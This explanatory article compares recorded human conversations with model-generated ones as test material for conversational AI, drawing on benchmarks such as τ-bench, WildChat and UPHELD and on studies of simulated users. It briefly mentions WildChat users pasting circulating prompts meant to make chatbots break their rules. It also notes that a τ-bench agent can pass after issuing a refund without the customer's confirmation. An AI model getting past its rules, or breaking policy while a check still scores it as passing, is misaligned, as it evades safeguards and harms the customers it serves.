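# Real conversation transcripts versus synthetic data as benchmarks for conversational language models

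## How tests of conversational models work

A conversational language model is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language, taking into account the conversation so far. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Others handle bookings and returns for airlines and shops. Developers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the result.

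The human turns in a conversation benchmark can come from logs or transcripts of real people, or a language model can write them. Recorded conversations preserve people's actual habits, including typos and omissions, but the people in them can't react to a new model. Generated conversations are cheap to produce in any quantity, but language models may not write the way people do. Researchers are still studying which material better predicts how a model will perform with real users, and the answer depends partly on how a test uses its conversations.

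### The parts of a benchmark

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reduces a conversational test to a user, an assistant, the history of messages between them and a rater. In a task about a refund, for example, the user asks for the refund and the assistant responds.

In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, a shopper called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions on sale. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she may have to choose. If so, she wants whichever option saves her the most money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent under test starts with only the shop's written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the order database. It has to learn everything else from Mei.

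Mei's messages are the human turns. They could come from a real shopper's past conversation, a paid participant typing live from a card that lists Mei's wishes, or a language model. Yao and colleagues used a simulated user, a language model told to play the human side of a live conversation.

The prefix is the conversation so far, up to and including the user message that the tested model must answer. It strongly affects how difficult the test is. If Mei has already given her order number and explained what she wants, the agent only has to do some arithmetic and make a database entry. If she has only typed that she wants her money back, the agent has to work out what to ask. The tester then chooses what to score, such as the agent's next message or the result of the whole conversation.

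The remaining part of the test is the scorer, which can simply compare the agent's reply with a stored one. This works badly for conversation because a good agent might quote the two amounts straight away or ask for the order number first, and at most one of those replies will resemble the stored one. Yao and colleagues ignore the wording almost entirely. Their program checks whether the database ends in the one correct state (bottle returned, money back to the right credit card, nothing else changed) and whether the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear somewhere in the agent's messages. The conversation passes or fails as a whole. The check is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass after breaking the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking Mei to confirm.

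When a result can't be checked against a database, a human rater or an LLM judge has to read the conversation. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or label replies. LLM judges make large tests affordable, but their preferences affect the results. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate how human various simulated users sound. Changing the judge changed the scores and, in some cases, the ranking of closely matched simulated users.

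### Static and interactive tests

In a static test, the conversation so far is fixed, regardless of what the tested model says. In an interactive test, the other speaker, human or simulated, responds to the model. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) made the same distinction for human raters, who could either review an excerpt or talk to the system themselves. Talking to the system takes more labour, but the paper predicted that it would give more reliable results.

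The choice between static and interactive tests is separate from the choice between recorded and generated data, although recordings are often used in static tests and language models often play live users. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) used generated text in a static test of interpreter programs. The programs worked from fixed scripts that a language model had extended to six turns from film and television subtitles. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used recorded data in an interactive test. It took five people's chats with role-playing characters, roughly 1,000 messages per person, trained one simulated user on each person's messages, and let these simulators talk freely to the models under test.

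A recorded conversation cannot respond to what the tested model says. To get a live partner from a recording, someone must first turn it into a simulator, which means a language model is once again writing the human turns.

Static tests can also be long. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) notes that a test builder can fix a whole sequence of user messages in advance. Those messages can't adapt to the agent's replies, however. Mei's third message, for example, agrees to a refund on her credit card whether or not the agent has offered one. The choice of what goes into the fixed set also biases the result. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, gives this bias as its reason for adding a second, interactive test. In that test, crowd workers chatted with each model about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns.

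### One refund, four tests

Suppose a real shopper with Mei's problem wrote to a shop's old chatbot, and the shop kept the log. The simplest test is to have a rater read the transcript and score the replies. The rater sees the shopper's own phrasing and where she lost patience, and the shop's records show whether she got her money. But the scores don't measure a new model, because the old chatbot wrote the replies.

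In a replay, the tester cuts an old conversation after one of the shopper's messages, gives the new model everything up to that point and scores its next reply. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (2020) describes this kind of testing as converting a dialogue into a set of one-step tasks, and as easy to run, reproducible and therefore useful for day-to-day checks during development. The model has to respond to a real person's words, but the log doesn't contain that person's answer to the new reply. If the model sensibly asks for the order number, the conversation stops there, and the rater has to guess whether the refund would have gone through.

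The new model also has to continue from the old chatbot's replies, which can affect its score. To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues took five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns and wrote a better and a worse version of the character's turns, keeping the human turns and the plot the same. Four models then continued each version. The better histories raised the models' mean score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These are small shifts from very few conversations, but a refund agent could face worse problems than flat prose in the earlier replies. If the old chatbot promised Mei a refund that the policy forbids, the new model has to start by taking it back.

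A simulated user lets the tester run a conversation to its end. The agent asks questions, the simulated shopper Mei answers, and the database shows whether the right item was returned. The tester can see whether the agent recovers from a misunderstanding or contradicts itself six messages later. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) lists consistency, adaptation and error recovery among the properties that static tests neglect. The tester can also run the test with the same shopper fifty times. But the test doesn't show whether real shoppers behave like Mei. Her instructions describe her as in debt, sad and very brief, and a language model's imitation of such a customer is weak evidence of how a real one types.

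Testing with live people adds behaviour that is otherwise missing. For example, people often leave out information. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, read 30 chats closely and found that in 16 of them the person's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. People can also report things that no database records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulated user's place on τ-bench tasks. Their survey offered a separate answer for cases where shop policy ruled out the request and the agent explained this correctly, which a pass-or-fail check scores the same as a completed refund.

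These participants, however, were playing customers described on cards and had no purchase of their own at stake. A trial with the shop's own customers avoids the role-play, but it exposes them to an unproven agent, and nobody has written down the right outcome for each customer beforehand. Testing with people is also expensive. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 collecting 909 conversations.

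### When the user's reactions change the result

People adjust their requests based on the responses they have received so far, and this can reverse a comparison between models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two email-writing models. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%, so the new model does at least as well on any fixed set of requests.

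Suppose 100 people use an old model and another 100 use a new one, all starting with a routine request. In each group, 10 people get an unusable draft and leave. The rest return with a difficult request if their draft was excellent, or another routine one if it was generic. The new model produces 80 excellent drafts and 10 generic ones, and the old model produces the reverse. In the second round, the new model therefore receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine.

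| | Fixed set, half routine and half difficult | Live, first round | Live, second round | Live, average of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 90% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| New model | 80% | 90% | 72.2% | 81.1% |

The better model scores lower on the live test because people trusted it with harder work. The success rate in an interactive test depends on both how well a model performs and what people choose to ask of it, so replacing a static test with an interactive one doesn't automatically fix the static test's problems. Li also proves that the two kinds of test must produce the same ranking when the new model's lead on the fixed set is large enough, relative to how far the requests shift and how unevenly the new model handles them.

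There is evidence that the choice between fixed scripts and live simulated users sometimes matters little. Haznitrama and Oh tested two interpreter programs both ways. Only 4 of 12 comparisons differed significantly, all with higher live scores, and the scripted tests cost a fraction as much. But an interpreter is close to the best case for a scripted test, because it passes on what other people say and has little influence on where the conversation goes. A refund agent's questions, by contrast, determine what the customer says next.

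### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular conclusion, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which concerns language-model benchmarks, distinguishes several aspects of validity. The choice between recorded and generated conversations mostly affects predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts results with real users.

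Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same score. In tests of conversational models, the score can depend on who plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the language model that played the shopper. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one shopper model and 75.9% with another. Real people's ratings also vary. Dou and colleagues found that when two people had worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, they rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of pairs, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9%. Some of that variation is probably noise, but some is presumably real, since the two people had different conversations and may have wanted different things. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain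 Dialog Systems* (2019) reports high disagreement even among raters who saw only a single reply in a fixed context.

The tested agent also varies from run to run. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k attempts. Suppose an agent handles Mei's return correctly in four runs out of five. Its single-attempt rate is 80%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The difference matters to a shop with thousands of customers like Mei. A stored transcript can't be used to measure it because it records only one run.

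### Ranking and level

A test can rank two models correctly and still give badly wrong success rates for both. Suppose a shop tests agents A and B. With real customers, A resolves 60 refunds in 100 and B resolves 50. With simulated customers who explain themselves clearly, A resolves 85 and B resolves 75. The simulated test gets the ranking and the ten-point margin right, but both success rates are 25 points too high. This error doesn't matter if the shop only wants to choose between the agents. But if it uses A's simulated result to decide how many staff it needs for unresolved refunds, it will plan for 15 in 100 instead of 40.

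A test with simulated users can also match the real overall success rate by accident. For example, if half of refund requests are simple and half are awkward, an agent might resolve 80% of the simple ones and 40% of the awkward ones with real customers, but 95% and 25% with simulated customers. Both averages are 60%, even though the test is off by 15 points on each group. The calibration error measures this mismatch by averaging the absolute gap between success rates with simulated users and with people across groups of tasks, which gives 15 points here.

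The best simulators tested by Dou and colleagues produced ratings whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.77 in mathematics tutoring and 0.70 in document writing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures are decent evidence that the simulated ratings fall in roughly the same order as the human ones, but not that they are equally high, because rank correlation ignores the level of the ratings. If every simulated rating had been two points higher, the correlations would have been the same.

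### A short history

Recorded speech between strangers was an early source of conversational data. Texas Instruments collected about 2,400 telephone conversations among 543 American speakers in 1990 and 1991, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (1993). Researchers who needed dialogues about bookings and purchases had people act them out. In the Wizard of Oz method, which Kelley introduced in 1984, users believe that they are talking to a program while a hidden person controls the replies. For *MultiWOZ* (2018), Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues adapted this method by using crowd workers in both roles, and gathered about 10,000 written dialogues. *Taskmaster-1* (2019) included 7,708 conversations in which a single worker wrote both sides. Once many people used chatbots, researchers could publish logs of what they typed, such as WildChat, which contains conversations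 from 2023 and 2024. Simulated users predate these logs. The early ones were programs that followed a predefined agenda by rule, and language models have since taken over this role because they can write the user's lines freely.

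## What counts as a real conversation and what counts as synthetic

A real conversation is a log or transcript in which people wrote or spoke the human turns. In a synthetic conversation, a language model generated those turns. The distinction depends only on the human side, so a chat log is real even though a chatbot wrote half of it, and a dialogue between two language models is synthetic even if a person later checks every line.

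Researchers often call conversations "real" or "synthetic", and they use "real" loosely. *ChatBench* (2025) compares simulated users with "real user-AI conversations". People typed those messages, but they were working through questions the researchers had chosen. A shop's log of a customer asking for a refund is real in a stronger sense, because the customer wants the refund.

### Three properties that come apart

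A conversation can be called real because a person wrote the words, because that person had the need the words express, or because nobody staged the exchange for research. A conversation can have some of these properties without the others. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a complaint and pastes it into a shop's chat window has a genuine need but didn't write the words. A study participant assigned the role of a customer returning a bottle writes every word but has no bottle to return. People recruited for a study to chat about their own lives, as in the message collection REALTALK, write their own words, but the exchange is staged.

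Social scientists can test whether a conversation was staged by asking whether it would have happened, and in the same form, if a car had hit the researcher on the way to work. A counselling session would have gone ahead, but a research interview wouldn't. The psychologist Jonathan Potter called this the "dead social scientist's test", and Golato, in *Naturally occurring data*, recommends it as a definition.

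| Kind of conversation | Did a person write the human turns? | Did that person have the need? | Was it free of staging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recording between people, such as a shop's phone calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat log | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| People acting out an assigned task | Yes | No | No |
| Dialogue by a professional writer | Yes | No | No |
| Real prefix with a new model's reply | Usually | Usually | Only up to the new reply |
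| Wholly generated conversation | No | No | No |

Acted and professionally written dialogues get the same answers in the table, but the table doesn't show whether the speakers had to respond to each other. Two people acting out a refund do, and they can misunderstand each other, while a writer who composes both sides already knows what each speaker means. Golato reports that role plays capture details of interaction that questionnaires miss, so acting preserves some features of real interaction even when the need is invented.

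Some collections fall between two rows. In Topical-Chat, pairs of people talked freely, but the researchers had given both partners snippets from Wikipedia, Reddit and the Washington Post to talk about. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares these dialogues with chatbot logs to see how people talk to machines, and lists the supplied reading as a confound because it could account for differences between the two sets.

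### WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a large chat log by paying for other people's chatbot use. In April 2023 they put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, and neither required an account. Before they could start typing, visitors had to accept an agreement about the collection and use of their data, then confirm in a second window that the team could publish or share it.

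The collection ran until 1 May 2024. Each request to the server included the whole conversation so far, so the team had to match earlier text, IP addresses and browser details to join 2.7 million turns into 1,054,528 conversations. These averaged about 2.5 exchanges, and only 41% went beyond the first.

The team released 1,039,785 of the conversations and held back the other 14,743 for a benchmark called WildBench. According to *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026), WildBench has 1,024 difficult tasks, each with five to ten points for a scorer to check. A test on these tasks replays real requests, and the model being tested writes new replies.

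User messages in WildChat are often incomplete. One user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without asking a question. Zhao and colleagues observe that such vague openings often take more than one exchange to clarify.

Even so, WildChat doesn't have all three properties throughout. Many users who wanted the chatbot to break its rules pasted in prompts that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one such prompt by 211 users, who presumably wanted the result but hadn't written the request. On a strict reading, WildChat also fails Potter's test, because researchers ran the two chatbots only to collect logs. This seems minor, since the researchers provided and paid for the chatbots but didn't tell anyone what to ask. A bigger worry is that visitors to Hugging Face and a few Reddit forums don't represent the general public.

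### UPHELD

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built their benchmark, UPHELD, from conversations commissioned for it rather than ones that arose from a real need. The three work at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and hired professional writers there. They gave the writers style guidelines and short scenario descriptions, such as a customer cancelling a subscription, a student choosing a major or a novice cooking a recipe for the first time. The instructions asked for long, exploratory dialogues without a predetermined outcome, and each writer could stop wherever the conversation came to a natural end. Typically two or three other professionals then reviewed each dialogue for coherence, naturalness and variety of style.

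*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports 800 conversations and 9,203 turns in its body, or about 11 turns per conversation, but gives different figures elsewhere. The abstract mentions more than 30,000 turns, the conference version more than 10,000, and a comparison table in the appendix only 53 conversations. The 30,000 figure may refer to the 30,715 replies that annotators rated.

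To produce those replies, the team cut each dialogue at every turn and had a model write the next turn without seeing the writer's. Five annotators then read the conversation so far, the writer's version and the model's version, without knowing where either came from. They rated how closely the two matched in content on a five-point scale and in style on a three-point scale. They also marked whether the model's version was a reasonable way to continue. As a check, the team included rephrased copies of the writers' turns and some random replies. As expected, the rephrased turns scored highest and the random ones lowest. Agreement on the rest was moderate, and all five annotators gave the same score in only about a quarter of cases.

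The content and style ratings therefore measure resemblance to one stored reply, so a different but equally good reply may score low. Subasic and colleagues argue that this risk is small in UPHELD because its dialogues are about completing tasks. They had GPT-4o answer 100 UPHELD turns twice, and the two answers had similar content 93% of the time, against 74% for open-ended questions. But two answers from the same model tend to agree more than answers from two different people, so this is weak evidence that the writer's reply was the only good one.

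Another of their results suggests that style plays a large part. They trained a version of Llama 3.1, an older open model, on UPHELD conversations that they had kept out of the test. Its content and style scores were about 40% higher than the base models' and comparable with GPT-5's. It seems more likely that the model learned these writers' manner than that it became as good a conversationalist as GPT-5.

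The invented needs can also be odd. One UPHELD user wants to make a pizza like they do in Italy, except that it shouldn't be a pizza, and then asks for inedible Italian ingredients. People do type such things to chatbots for fun, but a developer can't learn how often from this example, because it was made up by a writer who was told to avoid linear conversations.

### Hard cases

In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, paid participants read a description of a patient and asked a chatbot what to do. These are recorded conversations, since people typed the human turns, but the participants weren't ill. If the chatbot asks whether a headache gets worse in bright light, a real patient can check, but a participant whose description doesn't mention light has to guess or invent an answer. Participants may also leave out a symptom because they have forgotten part of the description, whereas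 patients leave out symptoms for other reasons.

Suppose a tester hires someone to ring a shop's real phone line and read a script. The voice, accent and line noise are genuine, but the caller doesn't need anything from the shop and didn't choose the words. Whether the call counts as recorded or generated should depend on who wrote the script. If a language model wrote it, the call is a generated conversation read aloud by a person. It may still be excellent for testing speech recognition, where the sound matters most, but poor for finding out what callers ask.

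Crowd workers who secretly use chatbots are harder to deal with, because a dataset may then be labeled human-written when a language model wrote some of its dialogues. Collections such as *MultiWOZ* (2018) and *Taskmaster-1* (2019) don't have this problem because they were released before ChatGPT. For dialogues that crowd workers have written since, the reliability of the label depends on how common the practice is.

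### How often crowd workers use chatbots

Estimates vary enormously, mostly because researchers have measured different things on different platforms. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that a chatbot seemed to have written. This counts researchers who had ever seen the problem, so it doesn't give the share of answers affected. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

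In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a five-minute survey about drones and logged what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm that a flagged answer came from a chatbot, but that uncertainty can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap.

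Looser measures give higher numbers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so this is at best an upper limit on chatbot use. Speed may also be a poor signal. Nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed chatbot answers told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast completion was one of the signs. But Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

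The best evidence so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). For this study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and their records of completed studies. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model read the chats that overlapped in time with a submission and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer. It found such help in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

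The 1% figure is reassuring, but it may be too low for dialogue writing. Most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the team didn't collect. The figure is an average over every kind of study on Prolific, and Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks. It may therefore be more common in dialogue writing, which takes longer than ticking boxes. But the count includes studies that allowed AI, and all 408 workers were regular ChatGPT users, both of which probably push the figure up.

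This concentration matters for benchmarks. If 20 people write equal shares of the dialogues and one uses a chatbot throughout, 5% of the "human" data is machine-generated. Payment decisions do little to discourage this. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the study's instructions clearly forbade AI, and the workers were paid for all of them.

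### The case for recorded conversations

The argument for recorded data is about sampling:

1. A test should predict how a model will do with the people who will use it.
2. How well it does depends on details of what those people write, including their wording, their omissions and their choice of requests.
3. Nobody knows these details well enough to write them to order.
4. Conversations taken from the conditions of use contain the details anyway, whether or not anyone has noticed them.
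5. So a test should use conversations taken from the conditions of use.

The first premise doesn't hold for every test. For example, a developer who is only checking whether an update broke the refund tool doesn't need a representative sample of customers.

Some researchers who study human conversation support the third premise. In *Improving Human Interaction Research through Ecological Grounding*, Albert and de Ruiter argue that theories researchers form before looking at natural interaction often fail to generalise outside the laboratory, and they recommend starting from natural data instead. According to a Rutgers University summary of their chapter, Potter and Shaw go further, arguing that researchers who could have used naturalistic material should have to justify choosing interviews or focus groups. Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chatbots, arguing that expert-curated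 datasets usually differ from real use.

Subasic and colleagues also prefer human data, arguing that text from language models carries persistent biases. But their argument requires only that humans wrote the text. The sampling argument also requires the other two properties, because a hired writer's idea of a customer is the kind of guess to avoid under the third premise. UPHELD can avoid the quirks of machine-written text and still misrepresent what customers want.

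The fourth premise is probably the weakest. A log samples the people who used one system at one time. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, point out that logs are tied to the version of the system that produced them, so they can't show what users would have done if the replies had been better or slower. WildChat's users were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If people learned in 2023 that a chatbot couldn't do their accounts, they may have stopped asking, which would leave few such requests in the log for testing a much more capable model.

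### The case for generated conversations

Krisztian Balog and ChengXiang Zhai are among the main advocates of simulated users. They want simulation to complement fixed test sets, user studies and live trials, and don't propose to abolish any of these. Their case comes to roughly this:

1. What a user says next depends on what the system has just said, so a test of a new system needs a user who can react to it.
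2. Live people can react, but they are expensive, they tire and learn as they go, and a bad new version may put off real customers.
3. A simulated user can react too. Testers can also rerun it, give it the traits of rare users, share its conversations without exposing anyone's private messages, and produce new ones when the old ones are no longer useful.
4. The simulated user behaves enough like real users for the conclusion that the testers want to draw.
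5. So testers should use simulated users, at least alongside people.

The point about reacting supports only interactive tests, since a stored synthetic conversation is as fixed as a log of a real one. The other advantages in the third premise also apply to stored conversations, and privacy is a substantial one. Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues had to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten or more languages, and lawyers reviewed every release. Most companies don't publish their logs.

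Simulators tend to be most needed for users who rarely appear in real logs, which is also where their accuracy is hardest to check. Balog and Zhai give the example of logs that come mainly from young, technically minded people, and suggest using a simulator to represent everyone else. If a shop's chat logs contain almost no customers over 80, a tester can simulate a hundred of them, but will have almost no real conversations to compare them with.

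The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Balog and Zhai accept this, writing that "without validity, the insights gained from simulation cannot be trusted". They also argue that a simulator needn't be perfect to be useful, and compare it with the test collections that researchers use to evaluate search engines. The relevance judgements in those collections are always incomplete, but the gaps usually don't change which search engine scores higher.

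The comparison is of limited help because it is about ranking, so it does not support a success rate that a shop could plan around. Missing judgements are also a different fault from biased ones. Gaps may affect every search engine about equally, whereas a simulator that is always clear and patient could favour agents that cope badly with muddled customers. This is a concern because, as Balog and Zhai note, current language models imitate idealised reasoning and lack human limits such as fatigue and poor memory. For example, a simulated Mei has her order number in every run, even though a real customer in her position may have deleted the email that contained it.

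## Do generated conversations read like recorded ones?

Simulated users are useful only if they behave enough like real ones, and one way to check is to measure how closely generated conversations resemble recorded ones. Here, a set of generated conversations is realistic if they differ from one another in the same ways and to the same degree as recorded ones do. Plausibility, by contrast, applies to a single conversation and means only that a reader could believe people produced it.

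A set of conversations can be unrealistic even if each one is plausible. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025) write in *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* that "plausibility is not realism". Suppose ten real shoppers open a chat with messages of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 20, 40 and 100 words, while ten simulated shoppers write between 18 and 22 words each. Both sets average 20 words. Each simulated message is plausible, since plenty of people write 20 words, but seven of the ten real shoppers wrote 12 or fewer. An agent that gets confused by messages of under five words will fail with three of the real shoppers and none of the simulated ones.

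### Three ways to compare

In most studies, researchers label every turn in the recorded and generated conversations, for example as formal or informal, and compare the proportions. They often summarise the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical and grows as they move apart. Many also run a significance test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The result depends heavily on sample size, so a tiny difference across thousands of turns can be significant when a large one across 50 calls isn't.

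Another approach is to ask a person or an LLM judge to tell recorded conversations from generated ones. If the two kinds read alike, the judge can only guess. In MirrorBench, Hathidara and colleagues show an LLM judge a recorded conversation and a simulated version of it, in random order, and ask which user sounds more human. In a separate test, the judge scores how closely the simulated user resembles the real one, from 0 to 1.

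LLM judges can be biased toward long or polite messages, among other things, so these scores are hard to interpret alone. As controls, Hathidara and colleagues also have the judge compare a human conversation with itself and a simulated conversation with itself. Identical conversations should get a resemblance score near 1 and a win rate near 50%. If a judge gives identical human conversations only 0.8, a simulated user that scores 0.75 is close to the practical maximum for that judge.

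However, the controls don't show how much two real people with the same goal would differ. A simulated user could score well below 1 and still be as close to the real user as another person. Hathidara and colleagues also offer a formula that rescales the win rate relative to the two controls. It fails when the judge is fair, because both controls are then about 50% and the formula divides by almost zero. Their main results use the unscaled win rates.

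MirrorBench treats a higher win rate as better, which is right for plausibility but wrong for realism. On a dataset of people answering clarifying questions, the judge picked the simulator, Claude 4 Sonnet, over the real person 84% of the time when the simulator knew only the topic. This means the judge told the two apart about as well as if it had picked the simulator 16% of the time, but with the labels reversed. The judge was also Claude 4 Sonnet, so it may have favoured its own style. When the simulator got a full description of the person's aims and manner, its win rate fell to 62%, while its resemblance score rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21.

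Researchers can also compare the order of conversational moves. Two sets of conversations may contain the same number of questions and suggestions, but in one the suggestions may come before anyone has explained the problem. To detect this, researchers label each turn by its function, then count which moves follow which or measure how the mix of moves changes from the start of a conversation to the end.

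### Messages to chatbots

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared simulated users with the real users in WildChat. They gave a language model a person's opening message and the chatbot's reply, and asked it to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have stopped. They describe the result as 100,000 paired dialogues, but only one message in each pair is simulated. This design keeps the comparison well controlled but can't show whether a simulated user becomes less realistic over twenty turns.

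The team first tried nine open models with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations, then ran three of the models on the full 100,000. They measured 21 features of each message, such as length, punctuation, politeness and topic, and correlated the simulated values with the real ones. This is stricter than comparing the two sets as a whole, because the simulated user has to write long messages in the same conversations where the real user did. The correlations were low, especially for syntax. The wording of the prompt affected the results more than the choice of model, which made little difference.

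Ivey and colleagues also had 12 people attempt the task. They did better than the models on syntax, but not on vocabulary, meaning or style. The models' low correlations are therefore probably due largely to how hard it is to guess what a stranger will type next. MirrorBench would benefit from a similar human baseline.

People did better than chance at predicting when a conversation would end, and much better than the nine models, which all did worse than chance. The simulated users continued the conversation in 87.1% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the model, although most WildChat conversations stop after one exchange.

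The simulated messages were also closer to the real ones when the person's first message was long, polite and free of typos. They were closer in storytelling conversations than in programming ones. In the version published in 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that the models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue, and do best with people who write like a language model.

Hathidara and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 used a richer vocabulary than real people on the clarifying-question dataset, but the simulators used a poorer one on another set of search conversations. The messages in that second set are so short that the measure isn't very reliable there.

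### Telephone calls and text messages

Speech is harder to imitate than chat, since phone speakers plan their words as they talk and react to each other within a fraction of a second. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compared 200 Switchboard telephone calls with six sets of about 200 calls written by language models. Each generated call had the same topic as a real one and speakers of the same age, gender and education. Paid readers then judged whether humans or bots had produced excerpts of at least 400 words.

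| Source of the calls | Mean words per turn | Standard deviation between calls | Excerpts judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 14.0 | 5.8 | 64% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52.7 | 9.1 | 35% |
| GPT-4, fuller prompt | 56.4 | 10.7 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to vary its turns | 83.6 | 11.1 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to use "oh" and "uh-huh" | 78.3 | 10.3 | 24% |
| Vicuna | 16.7 | 4.3 | 18% |
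| Wayfarer | 19.1 | 3.5 | 16% |

GPT-4 and Claude wrote turns four to six times as long as real ones. Vicuna and Wayfarer, two smaller open models, came close to the real average, but their calls varied less than real calls. Readers were also least likely to mistake their calls for human ones, while they judged one of the Claude sets, with turns six times as long as real ones, to be human about half the time. With only four or five excerpts per source, this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that sounding human is different from resembling human data.

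Transcripts of real speech can also look fake. When readers saw only four turns, they judged 44% of the real snippets and 38% of the generated ones to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged only 29% of the snippets from the openings of real calls to be human.

Some of the clearest differences were in small words. Real speakers said "uh-huh" about once per 100 words, usually as a whole turn to show that they were listening. Generated speakers almost never did unless the prompt told them to, and then they often kept talking. After being told to use such markers, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh". Generated speakers asked "how are you" in nearly every opening, compared with fewer than 30% of real openings. Generated speakers expressed pleasure at the conversation about as often as real ones, but more effusively, and many generated calls ended with two strangers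 arranging to talk again. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* reports that replies from Llama 2 and Mistral, two older open models, differed significantly from human turns in Switchboard in their mix of conversational functions.

Generated dialogues normally lack the long gaps and bursts of messages that occur in written chat between people. For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) paid ten young Americans to exchange at least 50 messages a day over 21 days. Each person had two partners, which gave ten conversations. The median reply took 2.2 minutes, but one took almost 28 hours. People sent 2.3 messages in a row on average, but one person sent 68 in a row.

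Lee and colleagues compared these chats with LoCoMo, a collection of similarly long conversations written by language models. They measured each speaker's range of emotions using entropy, which is zero for someone who is always cheerful and rises as messages spread more evenly over different emotions. Real people showed a wider range and differed more from one another, while generated speakers were more empathetic. But the real and generated speakers weren't matched for topic or background, and participants were told to chat like friends, so these factors may explain some of the difference.

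### Customer calls

Devanathan and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which makes software for contact centres, and had access to real customer calls in English, Spanish and two varieties of French. They generated conversations from each call's summary, sequence of topics and quality-control form, using five methods and mostly GPT-4.1-mini. They then compared 200 recorded calls with their generated counterparts on 17 measures. An LLM judge did the labelling, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human annotators.

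| Feature | Recorded calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with interactional disfluency | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Calls with excellent coherence | 50–60% | Nearly 90% |
| Calls where the agent's tone moves from factual to grateful | 30–50% | 60–70% |

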